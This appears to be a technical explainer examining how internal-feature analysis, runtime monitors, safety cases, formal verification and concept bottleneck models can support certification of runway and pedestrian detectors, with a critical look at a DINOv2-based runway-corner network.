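The network starts from DINOv2-S, the small version of the general image model DINOv2, which the team trained further on runway images. It divides a crop of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches and computes a vector of 384 activations for each patch. To this the team added only four weight vectors, one for each corner. The dot product of a corner's weight vector w with a patch's activation vector zₚ gives that patch a score. A softmax turns the 256 scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network's answer is the weighted average of the patch centres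 cₚ:

corner = Σₚ αₚ cₚ, where αₚ = exp(w · zₚ) / Σ_q exp(w · z_q).

For example, suppose a patch centred 105 pixels from the left gets a weight of 0.75, and its neighbour at 119 pixels gets 0.25. The network then places the corner at 0.75 × 105 + 0.25 × 119 = 108.5 pixels, so it can locate the corner much more precisely than the 14-pixel width of a patch.

The four weight vectors contain only about 1,500 numbers. The team deliberately kept this last step small so that it could do little computation. Whatever allows the network to find the corners must already be in the patch vectors, and an engineer can concentrate on those.

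The images came from four of the five sources in LARD 2.0. One is the flight simulator X-Plane. The other three, Google Earth, ArcGIS and Bing Maps, lay satellite pictures over a model of the ground. To imitate the detector, the team drew random crops until one contained the whole runway with a margin. About 64% of the dataset comes from airports with parallel runways, so the team marked which runway the network should find by painting a small square in the corner of the crop, red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre.

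On test images, the median error was 1.9 pixels and the mean was 4.4. Valentin and colleagues consider the median typically acceptable for calculating the aircraft's position, but they also write that on a typical approach, errors above two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres, mainly along the flight path. A rough calculation gives an error of similar size. In a LARD 2.0 image, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 13.3 pixels from 3 kilometres away. If one corner is two pixels off and the runway appears to span 15.3 pixels, the distance calculated from its width is only 2.6 kilometres.

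Half of the test images have an error above 1.9 pixels, so a large share must be near or beyond this limit. The mean is much higher than the median because of a long tail of difficult images, in which much of the runway is hidden or part of it is outside the frame.

### Sorting atoms into content and style

The team used K-SVD to learn a sparse dictionary of 512 atoms, with at most eight atoms representing each patch. Most patches show fields, sky or buildings, which would have dominated the dictionary, so the team learned it from five vectors per test image: one that summarises the whole image and the four patches with the most influence on the corners. Eight atoms reproduced more than 90% of the variation in these vectors. The team then encoded all 12 million test patches with this dictionary. More than 98% of those patches weren't used to learn the dictionary, and the 90% figure doesn't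 cover them.

The team sorted the atoms by comparing how often each was active in the four image sources. LARD 2.0 renders the same approaches in every source, so the runways stay the same while textures and colours change. An atom that responds to runway edges should be active about equally often in all four sources, but one that responds to X-Plane's artificial grass should be active mainly in X-Plane. The team measured this variation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the four rates divided by their mean. The table shows the calculation for two invented atoms.

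| Share of patches in which the atom is active | X-Plane | Google Earth | ArcGIS | Bing Maps | Mean | Standard deviation | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom A | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Atom B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.124 | 1.46 |

The lowest possible value is 0, and an atom that is active in only one source gets 1.73. Valentin and colleagues call the half of the atoms with the lowest variation "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". Atom A would almost certainly be contentful and atom B stylistic.

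They then looked at the patches that most strongly activated some of the atoms. The four content atoms they show responded to things like threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon, while the four style atoms responded to rendering artefacts and textures. This is encouraging, but they describe the selection as "slightly curated", and eight atoms are less than 2% of the dictionary.

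Cutting at the median always labels half the atoms as content. The method would report 256 content atoms even in a badly trained network where every atom responded to the style of one source or another, and it would label the same number stylistic in a network that had learned only runway structure. The number of content atoms is therefore no evidence that the network separates content from style. A fixed limit on the variation, chosen before looking at the network, would at least make it possible for a network to fail.

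Even an atom with very low variation may not represent the runway. It could respond to anything that is equally common in all four sources. The paper gives the example of clear skies, which are a real problem in this data because *LARD 2.0* restricts its images to the best weather, the only weather some of its sources can simulate. If the network used the clear sky to help place the corners, the method would count this as reliance on content.

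The horizon is a subtler case. On a standard approach, the runway's touchdown area always appears about 3 degrees below the horizon, whichever program renders the image. A network could learn to estimate the height of the runway's corners from the horizon, and would then tend to misplace them on an unusually steep approach. Relying on the horizon this way would be a shortcut, yet Valentin and colleagues list horizon lines among the features intrinsic to the task.

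The opposite mistake, counting a runway atom as style, can also happen. X-Plane builds its runways as three-dimensional models with their own textures, and *LARD 2.0* reports that a detector trained only on X-Plane did poorly on every other source. A network might well use one atom for X-Plane's runway edges and another for edges in satellite pictures. Both would represent the runway, but the X-Plane atom would get a variation of 1.73 and count as style.

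The four sources are also not four independent tests. Detectors trained on ArcGIS images worked reasonably well on Bing Maps images and vice versa, which suggests that the two look alike. All four sources produce computer-generated views, so none contains the glare, dirt or motion blur of a real camera. The team could make the test harder without new data by adding LARD 2.0's fifth source, Microsoft's Flight Simulator, which they left out. If the content atoms represent runways, they should be active at similar rates on its images too.

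### How much the output relies on content

Sorting the atoms doesn't show which ones the network uses to place the corners. For that, the team calculated a reliance score for each atom:

reliance of atom j = ‖W dⱼ‖ × average of |xⱼ|.

Here dⱼ is the atom's direction, W holds the weight vectors of the four corners, and ‖W dⱼ‖ measures how much the atom changes a patch's scores when it is present. The atom's strength in a patch is xⱼ, which is zero where the atom is inactive, and the average is over all patches of all images. An atom therefore scores highly if it is often active, strong when active, and well aligned with the weights.

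Content atoms received 82% of the total reliance. The team also trained a second version of the network from scratch, without DINOv2's pretraining. Figures in the table are averages over five training runs, and errors are in pixels.

| | Pre-trained network | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error on training images | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Mean error on test images | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Median error on test images | 1.9 | 3.2 |
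| Reliance on content atoms | 82% | 80% |

The two networks do almost equally well on their training images, but the one trained from scratch does much worse on new ones. Their reliance scores are nearly the same, well within the variation between training runs, even though the score is meant to show whether a network has learned something that generalises. An authority that accepted 80% as a pass mark would approve a network whose typical error is above the two-pixel limit.

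Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't explain the gap between the two networks. They still suggest that both perform well on the test set because they rely on content, but comparing two networks with the same score can't establish that. They do, however, present reliance on content as a minimum condition. The network trained from scratch may also use the runway's edges and markings but locate them less precisely. If so, a low score would still be a useful warning, even though a high one wouldn't show that a network is good.

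The score works as a warning only if it is low for networks that rely on style, and there are reasons to doubt that it would be. An atom gets a higher score the more often it is active. Content atoms, which are active in all four sources, may well be more active overall than style atoms, which are confined to one or two. If content atoms were four times as active on average, even random corner weights would place about 80% of their reliance on content. Repeating the calculation with random weights would show how much of the 82% comes from learning.

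The formula also doesn't account for the softmax. Suppose a haze atom adds 1 to a corner's score in every patch, while a runway-corner atom adds 10 in a single patch out of 255. The softmax depends only on differences in score between patches, so the haze has no effect, and the patch with the runway corner gets about 99% of the weight. But the formula averages over all patches, which gives the haze atom a reliance of 1 and the runway-corner atom only 0.04. The haze atom would therefore get 96% of the total reliance.

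The error can just as easily make the network look better than it is. An atom that is active in nearly every patch of every image would count as content, because its activation rate hardly varies between sources. It could add a lot to the content share without affecting where the network places the corners.

An intervention would avoid these problems. An engineer could remove the style atoms from the patch vectors, keep the reconstruction error, and measure how far the corners move, then do the same with an equal number of content atoms. This experiment would take unusually little compute, because only a few dot products and a softmax come after the patch vectors. The paper leaves removing individual atoms to future work.

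### Monitoring for missing content

The team also used the atoms to build a monitor. It rejects an image as "out of model scope" if the network's activations don't contain the features on which the corner positions are supposed to depend. The monitor works as follows:

1. For each corner, average the patch vectors using the same weights αₚ that determine the corner's position. Then average the results for the four corners.
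2. Encode this single vector with at most eight atoms from the dictionary.
3. Record only whether each atom is active (aⱼ = 1) or not (aⱼ = 0).
4. Calculate the probability that the image is within scope as σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼ aⱼ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The constant b can't be positive, so it biases the monitor towards rejecting the image. Because the weights βⱼ can't be negative, each active atom can only move the monitor closer to accepting it. Training also penalises the sum of the weights, which sets most of them to zero.

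Suppose b is −3, a threshold-marking atom has a weight of 2.5, and a runway-edge atom has a weight of 2. When both are active, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. If snow covers the markings and their atom is inactive, the sum falls to −1 and the probability to 0.27. An engineer investigating the rejection could see which atom was inactive, which is more informative than a report that the image was unusual.

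The team tested the monitor on ordinary crops and on crops from the same images with all four runway corners outside the frame. At one setting, the monitor used 34 of the 512 atoms and reached an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen ordinary crop higher than a randomly chosen crop without the corners; guessing would give 0.5.

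Even with an AUROC of 0.96, choosing a threshold is still difficult. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the crops without corners would also reject about 20% of the ordinary ones, and a threshold that caught 99% would reject about 44%.

Of the 34 atoms, 78% were content atoms, compared with 50% for a random choice. Valentin and colleagues treat this as support for their split. But the monitor was trained on all four sources together and limited to few atoms, so it would tend to use atoms that are useful in every source. Those are likely to be the atoms with low variation, whether or not they represent the runway.

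The choice of negative examples matters more. In the landing system, the monitor would receive a crop without a runway only if the detector had made a mistake, and the objects a detector mistakes for runways tend to look like them. A motorway or a taxiway would be a much harder test than a random crop, which may show only fields or sky. Some of the negatives may also be mislabelled because they do show a runway. A crop from the middle of a nearby runway has all four corners outside the frame, and so does a crop that shows only the parallel runway next to the target.

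Even a perfect result on this test wouldn't show that the monitor detects inaccurate corners in crops that do contain the runway, and the way it works gives some reason to expect that it often won't. The monitor ignores the strength of the active atoms. In the earlier example, moving a corner by two pixels takes a shift of about 14 percentage points in weight from one patch to its neighbour, and small changes in strength can cause this while the same atoms remain active. The monitor also averages over the four corners, so if a hangar hides one of them, the other three may supply enough active atoms for it to accept the image.

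In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) had already given "out of model scope" another meaning that fits the safety question better: any input on which the model gives a wrong answer. They argue that engineers should judge monitors by how many of the model's wrong answers the monitors catch. They simulated a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs for image classifiers. Even when the unfamiliar images showed classes that the classifier had never learned, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images.

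A runway experiment that does count errors gave much weaker results. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small YOLO model on the original LARD dataset and monitored the activations just before its output. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of test images, under a strict standard requiring an IoU of at least 0.7. The monitor caught only a fifth of these errors, or 4.0% of all images, and rejected another 6.6% of images on which the detector was right. With heavy artificial noise, the detector failed on 82% of images and the monitor caught about one failure in 17.

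Dario and colleagues used a different network and a different kind of monitor, so their figures don't predict how well the atom-based monitor would perform. But the figures do show how much harder it is to recognise a wrong answer than a missing runway.

### Writing the study out as a safety case

A safety case makes it easier to see where an argument has gaps, especially if its claims are precise enough for a computer to check. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, tried this for a pedestrian detector whose boxes were sometimes too small. They enlarged every box by fixed factors, in their example 1.9 in width and 1.2 in height. They wanted to prove that the enlarged boxes would always cover the pedestrian in the operational design domain. Their evidence was that the enlarged boxes covered every label in the training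 data, and that the training data represented the domain faithfully.

The proof failed because the argument left out the claim that the labels themselves covered the pedestrians. Once Cheng and colleagues added that claim, and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C then A covers C, a theorem-proving program could confirm the argument. They point out that an assessor who was 100% confident in both original pieces of evidence might have reported 100% confidence in the conclusion, even though it didn't follow from them. A confidence figure calculated from the evidence is therefore only an upper limit until someone has checked the logic.

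The parts of the runway study fit into a safety case, though the study doesn't set one out. The top claim would be that whenever the landing system uses the network's corners, they are accurate enough for guidance throughout the operational design domain. The table lists the sub-claims needed to support that claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence in the study | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The network usually places the corners accurately | Median error of 1.9 pixels on test images | Partial: many errors are near or above two pixels, and there are no real photographs or bad weather |
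| 2. The atoms describe what the network computes | Eight atoms reproduce over 90% of the variation in selected vectors | Partial: the study reports no corner errors for the rebuilt vectors |
| 3. Content atoms represent the runway | Steady rates across four sources, and pictures for four atoms | Weak: anything common to all the sources also qualifies |
| 4. The corner positions depend mainly on content atoms | 82% of the reliance score | Weak: the score can miss an atom's real effect, and there was no intervention |
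| 5. A network that depends on content atoms stays accurate in untested conditions | None | **Missing** |
| 6. The monitor rejects images in which the content is absent | AUROC of 0.96 on crops without the corners | Partial: the test contains no deliberately runway-like negatives |
| 7. If the monitor accepts an image, the corners are accurate | None | **Missing** |

The argument also rests on several assumptions. The detector must supply a crop that contains the right runway, and the coloured square must identify it correctly. The four image sources must cover the ways a runway can look to the aircraft's camera. The network on the aircraft must have the same weights as the one the team analysed.

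If the coloured square indicates the left runway when the aircraft has clearance for the right one, the network may accurately find the corners of the wrong runway. All the content atoms would be active, so the monitor would not reject the image. Another part of the system has to prevent this error.

Sub-claim 2 is weaker than the 90% figure suggests, because even a small reconstruction error can change the output considerably, as it did in Motzkus and Bernhard's driving planner. The team could check for this by calculating the corners from the reconstructed patch vectors and comparing the errors with those from the original vectors. If the median error rose from 1.9 pixels to 6, the atoms would be leaving out information that the network needs.

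The missing sub-claims are like the missing claim about labels in the pedestrian case. Suppose the study's evidence were perfect, so that the atoms rebuilt every vector exactly, every content atom represented the runway, the network relied on nothing else, and the monitor had an AUROC of 1. The top claim still wouldn't follow, because the landing system needs accurate positions as well as the right features, and a network could rely entirely on the runway's edges and still place them three pixels too far to the left.

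Sub-claim 7 would be easy to test because the team already has the monitor and the true corners for every test image. They could sort the images by the monitor's score and check whether the error falls as the score rises. If the accepted images had a mean error of 2 pixels and the rejected ones 15, the monitor would be useful for detecting inaccurate corner predictions as well as absent runways. If the errors were similar in both groups, an applicant would have to drop the monitor from this part of the argument.

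An applicant could also support sub-claim 7 with a check on the corners themselves. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that rejects corners that don't fit the runway's known shape, and the 2026 paper lists combining the two as future work. The check can miss errors when there are only four corners. They provide eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six, which leaves only two to reveal a mistake. If all four corners are wrong in a way that matches the view from somewhere else, the check will accept them.

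Sub-claim 5 is harder to support, although it is the main reason to look inside the network. The team would have to predict from the atoms which networks will work under a new condition, and then test the predictions. For example, they could train several networks, rank them by how far their predicted corners move when the content atoms are removed, and check whether the ranking predicts their errors on real landing footage.

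Valentin and colleagues identify much of the work that remains before an authority could use the evidence. They would want a formal specification of which atoms should be content for the task, an analysis of how completely the dictionary covers the network's features, and a check that the results are stable when the network is retrained. The specification would also fix the problem with the median. An applicant would have to say in advance, for instance, that the network should have atoms for runway edges and threshold markings and should not depend on the sky.

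The method would need a further step before it could apply to a detector. The corner network doesn't check whether a runway is present, because every crop it trained on contained one. A detector does this for every candidate box, so a certification argument for a detector would have to cover false detections, such as boxes around motorways, as well as misplaced boxes.

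## What can be done with an internal feature once it is understood?

An engineer who has found a haze feature in a runway detector can try to remove the detector's dependence on it. Engineers can also use features to check requirements and monitor a detector in service, or they can design a detector whose features have names from the start.

### Correcting the model

Nearly all the training images for the haze detector in the earlier example showed haze, so its developers could add images from clear days and retrain it. If the labels caused the shortcut, as they partly did for the grape detector, the developers could redraw the labels. They could also suppress the feature directly by making the edit from an ablation test permanent.

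Suppressing the haze feature is quick and leaves the detector's weights unchanged, so most of the existing evidence about other features still applies. But the detector may also have used the haze feature legitimately, for instance to compensate for low contrast. Suppressing it also won't make the detector use the runway's edges if it never learned to.

Retraining can teach the detector to use the edges, but it can also replace one shortcut with another. Suppose the developers retrain the detector with the haze feature suppressed, and it then finds 90% of runways in the clear test images, up from 20%. Those images were all taken in the early morning, when shadows are long. The detector has learned to look for shadows, so at noon it finds only 35% of runways. An engineer who checked only the haze feature would wrongly conclude that the retraining had worked.

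A more careful repair might go like this:

1. Before changing the detector, collect images that separate the shortcut from the object, such as runways without haze and haze without runways.
2. Add data, correct labels or suppress the feature, and retrain if necessary.
3. Test the new detector on these images and on the ordinary test set.
4. Learn a new sparse dictionary from its activations, since retraining may have changed what the old directions mean, and look for other features that affect the boxes without belonging to runways.
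5. Test the detector on images from a source that played no part in the repair.

The measured results support only parts of this procedure. Motzkus and Bernhard improved a driving planner's score by suppressing three suspicious units, but they reported no comparison with suppressing random units. Wang weakened the grape detector's shortcut by redrawing boxes, but had found the shortcut from the detector's output and the labels, not from its activations. Neither result shows that understanding an internal feature leads to a better repair of an object detector than good tests would.

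### Checking rules about concepts

Engineers can use the concept models described earlier to check a requirement such as Schwalbe's "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) used these models to check a similar rule, "heads and limbs belong to a person", at every pixel of an image.

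The concept models and the detector both return confidences between 0 and 1, so the team used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If a is the degree to which a pixel shows a body part and b is the degree to which it belongs to a detected person, then in one version of the logic the truth of the rule is 1 − a + ab. The alarm is 1 minus this value, or a(1 − b).

Suppose the concept models give a pixel 0.6 for "leg" and 0.5 for "arm". The logic combines these into 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 for "body part". If the pixel lies in a person box with a score of 0.9, the alarm is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08. If no box covers the pixel, the alarm is 0.8, and the detector may have missed someone. The team averaged the alarms over windows of 33 by 33 pixels and used the highest average as the image's score.

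The researchers tested the rule on Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1. An image counted as faulty if the detector missed a large enough patch of a person. At one alarm threshold for EfficientDet, the rule caught at least 98% of the faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct.

This threshold seems barely better than raising an alarm on every image. The study also reports F10, which combines precision and recall but gives recall far more weight. The best F10 for EfficientDet was 0.993 in every version of the logic. Raising an alarm on every image would give the same score if about 58% of the images were faulty, and about 58% of the alarms would then be correct. For Mask R-CNN, the same calculation gives 28%, which fits the study's figure of 27.7% faulty images. A much stricter threshold looks more useful. It caught only about a tenth of the faulty images, but at least 95% of its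 alarms were correct.

The team also tried the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, to find person boxes around things that aren't people. The AUROC was at least 0.88, but the best F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was only 0.25. False boxes of this kind made up just 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's person boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's, so even a low false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than correct ones.

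Such rules are limited because the concept models take the detector's own activations as input. If fog prevents the network from representing a leg, the detector may miss the person and the concept model may miss the leg, in which case the rule raises no alarm. The rule is also automatically true wherever the concept models find nothing, which helps explain why both detectors scored above 0.97 out of 1 for overall consistency despite their many errors.

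The rule was more useful for choosing images for people to inspect. In the worst-scoring images, Schwalbe and colleagues noticed that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box when something in front of a person split the visible body into separate parts, and it seemed to confuse people with animals and puppets. The team proposed adding training images of people obscured in this way, but didn't test whether this would help.

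Concept models need labelled examples. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid this with CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images to give matching images and texts similar vectors. They fit a linear map that converts a network's activation vectors into CLIP's image vectors as accurately as possible. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine between the converted vector and CLIP's average vector for several captions about the concept. Developers can then write formal specifications such as

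predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

One specification requires the strength of "wheels" to exceed that of "ears" whenever the network answers "truck". An image with strengths of 0.24 for "wheels" and 0.17 for "ears" would satisfy it. Developers can check the specification on a set of test images or try to prove it for a whole region of possible inputs. The paper demonstrates the specification language on an image classifier with ten classes.

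A network can represent a concept without using it, so this specification does not ensure that the network predicts "truck" for the right reasons, although Mangal and colleagues present it as a way to do so. The haze detector might satisfy "predict(runway) ⇒ runway edges > haze" on every test image and still use the haze to place its boxes. A proof would also depend on how accurate the map is and on whether CLIP recognises runway edges correctly.

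### Proving that a box survives small changes

Formal verification of detectors also uses precise specifications, but they concern pixels instead of concepts. Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, considered every image that differs from a given photograph by at most δ at each pixel. They wanted to prove that the detector's box keeps an IoU above a threshold τ with the true box in all of them. If I is the area that the boxes share and U is the area they cover together, this is the same as

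I − τU > 0.

The team added this calculation to the network as extra layers. They then gave the extended network to an existing verification program, which either proves the property, finds an image that violates it, or runs out of time.

For two small networks, one that located runways and one that located handwritten digits, the program proved the property at a δ of 0.0001 and found violations at 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the proof at 0.0001 covers no 8-bit image except the original.

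The team also tried YOLOv5 on photographs shrunk to 64 by 48 pixels. Every attempt ended in a violation or a timeout. The paper's conclusion suggests that the method proved YOLOv5 robust in some cases, but the results contain no such proof.

Exact methods have remained limited to small networks. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at two or three convolutional layers plus a few others, and notes that even a basic calculation of YOLO's output ranges could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. Its method instead uses random sampling, running the detector on thousands of slightly disturbed copies of an image and constructing a region that contains nearly all of the raw outputs. It then checks that non-maximum suppression would leave a correct box for every point in the region. If the check fails at some point, the method estimates how close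 the network's real outputs come to that point, cuts the unreachable part out of the region and checks again.

With 37,000 samples, the method gives 98% confidence that an object disappears in at most 2% of the disturbed copies of a photograph. It was applied to eight YOLO models on 100 photographs, with random changes of up to one or two steps of brightness per pixel. Unlike the exact methods, it includes non-maximum suppression and works on detectors of practical size. But the guarantee assumes a particular distribution of noise, and rare or deliberately chosen disturbances could still make an object disappear.

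A simpler test can support the same guarantee for an object. If the detector finds the object in all of 194 randomly disturbed copies, the guarantee follows from the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, because 0.98¹⁹⁴ is just under 0.02. The extra samples in the more elaborate method describe the network's possible outputs more fully, which engineers can use to bound the IoU. In the experiments, these bounds still differed by 0.39 to 0.53 on average from the values a deliberate attack produced.

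None of these results depends on what a feature means. The haze detector could get such a guarantee for every hazy photograph, because changing each pixel's brightness by a step or two doesn't remove the haze, but it would still miss most runways on a clear day. In a safety case, the guarantee could support a claim about sensor noise, but not a claim that the detector relies on the runway.

### Monitoring a detector in operation

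A monitor can check a detector's activations on every image during service. The simplest activation-pattern monitor records which units are on and off for training images that the detector handled correctly. In service, it raises an alarm if the current pattern differs from every stored one in more than a few units. For example, if the closest stored pattern is 1101 and the current one is 0111, they differ in two units.

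Monitors that flag unfamiliar activation patterns are easy to build because nobody has to understand the units. However, an engineer who investigates an alarm learns only that the pattern was unfamiliar, and the detector's answer may still be correct. Such monitors can also miss errors. The one that Dario and colleagues attached to a YOLO model caught only a fifth of the model's errors.

Concepts can make an alarm easier to interpret. For example, the runway network's out-of-model-scope monitor shows which atoms are inactive. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) builds on Mangal and colleagues' comparisons between concepts, but analyses them statistically instead of trying to prove them. It builds profiles of the concepts typical of correct and incorrect predictions, and measures how far a new image differs from each profile.

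Engineers can also use activation patterns before deployment to predict where a detector will fail. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) tried this with SqueezeDet, a detector for self-driving cars, in scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They described four difficult traffic scenarios in Scenic, a language that generates random scenes fitting a description. For each scenario, they created 950 images to find rules and another 950 to test them.

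The game supplied facts about each scene, such as the weather and the other cars' distance, colour and model. Standard algorithms then searched for rules that linked these facts to correct or incorrect detections. In a second version, the team first found an on/off pattern in one of SqueezeDet's layers common among correct detections, and another common among incorrect ones. They then divided the images by whether these patterns were present before searching for rules.

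The table compares the best rule from each version. The first three columns of figures give the share of images that SqueezeDet handled correctly, and the last three give the share it got wrong. Within each group, a higher figure means a more precise rule.

| Scenario | Correct: all images | Rule without activations | Rule with activations | Incorrect: all images | Rule without activations | Rule with activations |
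|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crossing a traffic island | 65.3% | 84.3% | 89.4% | 34.7% | 87.2% | 73.0% |
| One car hiding another | 72.3% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 27.7% | 41.8% | 44.9% |
| Cars merging in sun glare | 61.7% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 38.3% | 83.4% | 49.4% |
| Cars changing lanes | 89.6% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 10.4% | 57.3% | 17.6% |

Activation patterns improved the rules for correct detections in all four scenarios, though usually by about a percentage point. For failures, which matter more for safety, they gave worse rules in three of the four. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a common pattern among failures. The best pattern covered at most 28% of them, so the detector probably failed for several different reasons.

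The rules were easy to understand. At the traffic island, SqueezeDet did well when the other car was more than about 11 metres away and usually failed when a particular model of car was within 9 metres. This is useful to know about a driving system, since one would expect close cars to be easier to detect. But the failure rules missed most failures in the test images, so they are better for generating difficult scenes than for deciding when to trust the detector. A real car would also need another sensor to measure the distance, because it wouldn't have the game's exact data.

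A monitor can use concepts without examining the detector's activations. In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) crop the image to each detected box and pass the crop to a second, smaller network. This network predicts which parts are visible, such as a head, leg, wheel or licence plate, and then uses only these predictions to classify the crop as a person or a car. The monitor raises an alarm if this classification differs from the detector's.

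The second network converts the crop to a map of edges that depends little on colour and lighting. Artificial fog reduced the network's accuracy on people from 89% to 35% without this step, but only from 87% to 85% with it.

The monitor did poorly at first as a check on a detector. It caught 4% of the boxes that YOLOv5 drew around people in COCO where the labels showed none, and 12% of such boxes for cars. When the team looked at more than 50 of these boxes that the monitor had accepted, most contained an object that the labels had left out or marked inaccurately, so the true figures may be higher.

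The results were much better after Keser and colleagues retrained the second network on SqueezeDet's mistakes in KITTI, a set of driving images. The network then caught 95% of the false pedestrian boxes, and 72% of its pedestrian alarms were correct. For cars, it caught 56% of the false boxes, and 81% of its alarms were correct. However, they don't report what share of SqueezeDet's boxes were false, so we can't easily tell how much better this is than raising an alarm on every box. They also don't report whether the part predictions were still accurate after retraining, which used labels only for true and false boxes.

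Since the second network receives only the crop, its output can differ from the detector's even when the detector's own features are misleading. This makes the check more independent than a concept model that reads the detector's activations. But the check provides no evidence about what the detector has learned. If the haze detector happens to put its box on a real runway, the box will pass. The check also can't detect a missed pedestrian, because without a box there is no crop.

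### Designing for understanding

Keser and colleagues' second network is a concept bottleneck model, a 2020 design that computes every prediction from scores for named concepts. An engineer can read these scores, change one, and see how the prediction changes. In principle, the engineer doesn't have to search for the features afterwards, because training assigns each score its meaning.

Restricting a network to decide only from features that people understand usually lowers its accuracy. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a network that judged pain from sheep's faces, making a three-way decision from eight numbers describing the face. Its agreement with the correct answers was 0.524, on a scale where chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. A similar network without this restriction reached 0.609. The scores varied by 0.05 to 0.08 between test rounds, so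 the size of the loss is uncertain.

A good concept score can be misleading. In the same study, the network predicted the state of the facial regions correctly 80.1% of the time, but always guessing the most common state of each region would have been right 86.9% of the time. The network did worse because it gave up some accuracy on common states to detect rare ones, which matter more for recognising pain. An average over all the concepts hides both this weakness and its cause. The study recommends reporting how often the network recognises each concept when it is present, alongside how common the concept is.

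A bottleneck can also avoid losing accuracy by letting its concept scores carry information other than the concepts they are named for. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines models that identify bird species from concepts such as wing colour. The reported accuracy of such models is typically above 70%, but classifiers given only the correct concept labels, without the photographs, reached only about 37%. The rest of the accuracy must come from information that the labels don't contain. Some of this information may be harmless, such as how curved a beak is, which a yes-or-no label can't express. But the score for "curved beak" may also respond to other signs of the species elsewhere in the picture, in which case its name is wrong.

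One way to test whether a model's "curved beak" score depends on the beak is to cover the beak and see whether the score changes. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another test, which swaps the final classifiers of separately trained models. Suppose one model has learned to give "red wing" a score of 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another. Its own classifier can use this difference to tell the species apart, but a classifier from another model can't, so accuracy falls sharply after the swap.

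Some designers add unnamed units alongside the concepts to recover accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that part of the prediction then depends on units that people can't interpret. It proposes keeping every unit in the bottleneck named and training the final classifier to imitate a more accurate opaque network. This may narrow the accuracy gap, but the final classifier still can't use information that the concept scores leave out.

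Enforcing concepts during training is less restrictive. The training algorithm minimises

detection error + λ × concept error,

where the second term measures how badly some chosen units predict labelled concepts, and λ sets how much this matters. Schwalbe includes concept enforcement among the methods for a safety argument under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard. The rest of the network remains free to use other features, so detection accuracy may suffer less, but the detector can learn the required concepts and then ignore them. Engineers would still need interventions to show that the boxes depend on them.

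The accuracy losses above were all measured on classifiers. A detector could pass each candidate box through a bottleneck before deciding its class, but it also has to place the box, and it can't determine where the car ends just from knowing that a wheel is present. The bottleneck would also have to include the positions of parts. The runway-corner network offers a partial alternative, since it calculates positions in a final step simple enough for an engineer to follow. But its patch vectors aren't labelled, so someone still has to interpret them to find the features, though the design makes that search easier.

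## How far can evidence about internals be trusted?

Every use of a feature described so far assumes that engineers have identified the feature correctly. If a "haze" unit in a runway detector actually responds to low contrast of any kind, suppressing it may damage the detector, and a monitor built on it will raise false alarms. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often show that people can understand an explanation but pay less attention to whether it matches what the network computes, which "rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful."

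Their survey is mainly about language models, but the framework it proposes also suits detectors. The table applies the framework's five dimensions to Grounding DINO's hand unit, which may cause false "knife" detections.

| Dimension | What it asks | A possible check on the hand unit |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the measured effects of interventions? | Compare each unit's relevance score with the fall in the knife score when engineers remove that unit |
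| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components explain? | Count the false knives that remain without the unit |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Learn several dictionaries and look for a hand unit in each |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove the unit, activate it in images without hands, and check other detections |
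| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the model? | Ask people which new photographs will produce false knives |

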